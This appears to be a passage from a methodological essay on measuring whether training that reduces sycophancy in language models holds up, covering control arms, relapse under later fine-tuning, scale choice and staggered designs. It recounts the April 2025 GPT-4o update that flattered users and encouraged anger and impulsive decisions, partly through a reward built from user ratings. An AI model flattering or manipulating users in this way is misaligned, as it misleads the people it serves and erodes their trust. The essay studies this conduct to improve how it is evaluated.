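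A control arm doesn't cancel a measurement error that training makes worse. At first, Gupta and colleagues read each answer from the first token of the reply. For Llama, this reading disagreed with the written answer on 6.9% of prompts before training and 19.7% after BCT, which made BCT appear to increase how often the model followed new types of cue. They corrected the error by scoring the written answers instead.

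### Relapse compared with an untrained copy

The same researchers then fine-tuned each trained model on 2,000 harmless instruction examples and measured cue following again. They gave the original model the same fine-tuning. The table shows the results for Gemma on the trained type of cue, in percent.

| First training | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Relapse share | Control-adjusted relapse |
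|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 58.9 | – | – |
| BCT | 11.6 | 18.5 | 18.7 | −7.9 |
| ACT | 24.1 | 33.0 | 35.5 | −4.4 |
| AttCT | 25.7 | 36.3 | 45.2 | 2.6 |
| RMCT | 9.1 | 19.9 | 26.9 | 2.0 |

The relapse shares, from 0.187 to 0.452, suggest that between a fifth and almost half of the improvement wore off. But the original model, which had no improvement to lose, also followed the cue more often, by 9.9 points. The control-adjusted relapse subtracts that rise:

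[(follow-up − posttest) − (rise in the untrained copy)] ÷ (baseline − posttest).

BCT's adjusted relapse is (6.9 − 9.9) ÷ 37.4, or about −8%. All four adjusted values are so close to zero that variation between seeds could account for them. One minus the adjusted relapse equals the gap between the two arms at follow-up divided by the gap at posttest. BCT's gap was 37.4 points before the harmless fine-tuning and 40.4 after it, so its effect had not shrunk relative to a model without the training.

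However, the original model was fine-tuned only once, so the study's seed variation doesn't include chance variation in that run. If a second run had raised the model's rate by 6 points instead of 9.9, the adjusted relapse would be about 10 percentage points higher for BCT and 17 for AttCT. A control arm needs repeated runs as much as the trained arm does, especially when the results for every method depend on the same control.

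The reassuring result also applies only to the trained type of cue. On new types of cue, the adjusted relapse on Gemma was 42% for ACT and 50% for AttCT, well beyond the variation between seeds. These shares amount to only four or five extra points of cue following, because the first improvement was small. They also come from an older scoring method that the researchers had since corrected elsewhere. On Llama, with the trained type of cue, the raw relapse shares ranged from 29% to 67%. After adjustment, the largest was 16%, for ACT. It was positive in all three runs, but its interval included zero.

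The fine-tuning was also fairly mild. It lasted 125 steps and trained a new adapter while keeping the old one unchanged. In de la Fuente and Conmy's experiments, this approach eroded a behaviour less than training the old adapter further.

### Points, log-odds and unequal starting levels

Subtracting the control's rise assumes that a percentage point means the same at every level. If later training raises the trained model's rate from 10% to 20% and the untrained model's from 50% to 57%, subtraction gives a difference of 3 points. Log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a rate p, stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, where rates have little room to change.

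| Scale | From 10% to 20% | From 50% to 57% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 10 | 7 |
| Log-odds | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| Net share of previously resisted cues that now succeed | 11% | 14% |

The trained model's rise is somewhat larger than the untrained model's in points, almost three times as large in log-odds, and smaller as a share of the cues each model previously resisted. More data cannot settle which comparison is right, because the three measure different things.

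Something similar happened with RMCT on Llama. Its rate rose by 15.0 points, from 4.2% to 19.2%, while the original model's rose by 14.4, so the adjusted relapse is only about 1%. In log-odds, RMCT's rise was 2.8 times the original model's. Points suit estimates of how many more users will get a wrong answer. Log-odds suit estimates of how far an underlying tendency has shifted, assuming that the later training adds about the same amount to that tendency whatever its starting level.

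This difficulty also arises with products of different companies. At posttest, two branches of one checkpoint have a common starting point, so any difference between them has the same direction on every scale. If the intervention succeeded, they no longer have a common starting point when the later training begins. The follow-up can still show clearly that the trained model is better than the control, but whether its lead has shrunk may depend on the scale, so researchers should choose one before they see the results.

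### Reversal and the GPT-4o rollback

In a reversal design, researchers withdraw a treatment to see whether the old behaviour returns. This adds little when they have the checkpoints from before and after training, but it is useful for a live service, where the users and their conversations also change from day to day.

OpenAI carried out an unplanned reversal in April 2025. According to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on April 24 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. Late on April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. The next day it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

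The timing makes it very likely that the update caused the behaviour. The problem was evident within three days of the rollout, and OpenAI says that the restored version gives more balanced responses. But OpenAI's pre-release checks included no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI published no rates for the three periods, so the size of the change is unknown. OpenAI also introduced a new system prompt before it restored the old model, so either change could have caused the return to normal. Testing both models with both prompts would have separated the two effects. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also announced further changes to training and system prompts, so the service didn't simply return to its earlier state.

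The rollback also could not show which part of the update caused the sycophancy. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. To test this, OpenAI would have had to train copies of the model with different combinations of the changes, because testing each change separately misses effects that appear only in combination.

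Before the release, OpenAI had also run A/B tests, which compare users who receive the new version with users who keep the old one. This design is better than any before-and-after study in one respect, because it has a concurrent control group of real people. But a control group only helps to explain changes in what a study measures, and these tests measured ratings, preferences and usage. The tests did not detect the problem because the users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Thumbs-up ratings were also part of the new reward, so the tests partly measured what the training had optimised. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it based on the user data.

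### Staggered designs

When a treatment can't be withdrawn, or its effects remain after withdrawal, behavioural researchers often introduce it at different times for different people, settings or behaviours, and measure all of them throughout. If each one changes only when its own treatment begins, an outside event is an unlikely explanation, because it would have to happen several times, each time just as a treatment began.

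A team can do this with several behaviours of one model. Suppose the team trains against three failings, one at a time. The table gives invented failure rates.

| Measurement | Yields to objections | Accepts false premises | Praises weak work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| After training on objections | 15% | 39% | 58% |
| After training on false premises | 17% | 12% | 59% |
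| After training on honest feedback | 18% | 13% | 20% |

Each rate falls at the training stage that targets it. A more lenient judge or a general effect of further training would probably have lowered all three rates at once. The first two columns also provide follow-up measurements, because the later stages serve as further training for behaviours the model learned earlier.

The design's results are harder to interpret when one kind of training affects several behaviours. If training on objections had also cut the acceptance of false premises to 20%, the training might have generalised, or the judge might have changed. Retesting the original checkpoint would reveal a change in the judge, but only a control arm could show whether neutral training has the same effect. The order of the stages also matters, because the model that learns to give honest feedback has already learned to resist objections.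 To check this, a team can train several copies in different orders.

A company can stagger an update to a live service by giving it to randomly chosen groups of users at different times. Groups still waiting serve as controls for the groups that already have the update. If OpenAI had measured sycophancy this way over several weeks, it could have compared the two versions on the same days and stopped the rollout before the update reached everyone.

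### When an uncontrolled study is enough

A developer choosing between two finished models is comparing complete packages, so sham training is unnecessary. A paired test on the same day, with suitable items, shows which model behaves better. The old model already serves as the untrained copy. The same applies to a regulator or customer who wants to know whether a new release is worse than the last one.

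A study can also do without a trained control when nothing else could plausibly have produced the result. If a model has learned to introduce itself by a newly invented name, its training must have contained that name. A large effect is a less reliable reason to omit the control, since the 52-point gain from an irrelevant sentence in the boxing experiment would have seemed implausible before anyone tried it.

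Uncontrolled studies are also useful for screening. A team with twenty ideas for reducing sycophancy can give each a single run, compare it with the stored baseline, and save the control arms and repeated seeds for the most promising few. The main risk is discarding a method that may work. For example, BCT seemed to do nothing for Llama on new types of cue until the researchers compared it with the same training without the cue.

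Someone who recommends a recipe to other developers needs both repeated runs and a control arm, because they are making a claim about an ingredient's effect on models that nobody has trained yet. Anyone who claims that an improvement survives or wears off under later training also needs both. The control for that claim requires only the old checkpoint and another run of the later training. If even this takes too much compute for a very large model, the team can run the controls on a smaller one from the same family. However, the self-training control had opposite effects on Gemma and Llama, so such results may not carry over from one model to another.
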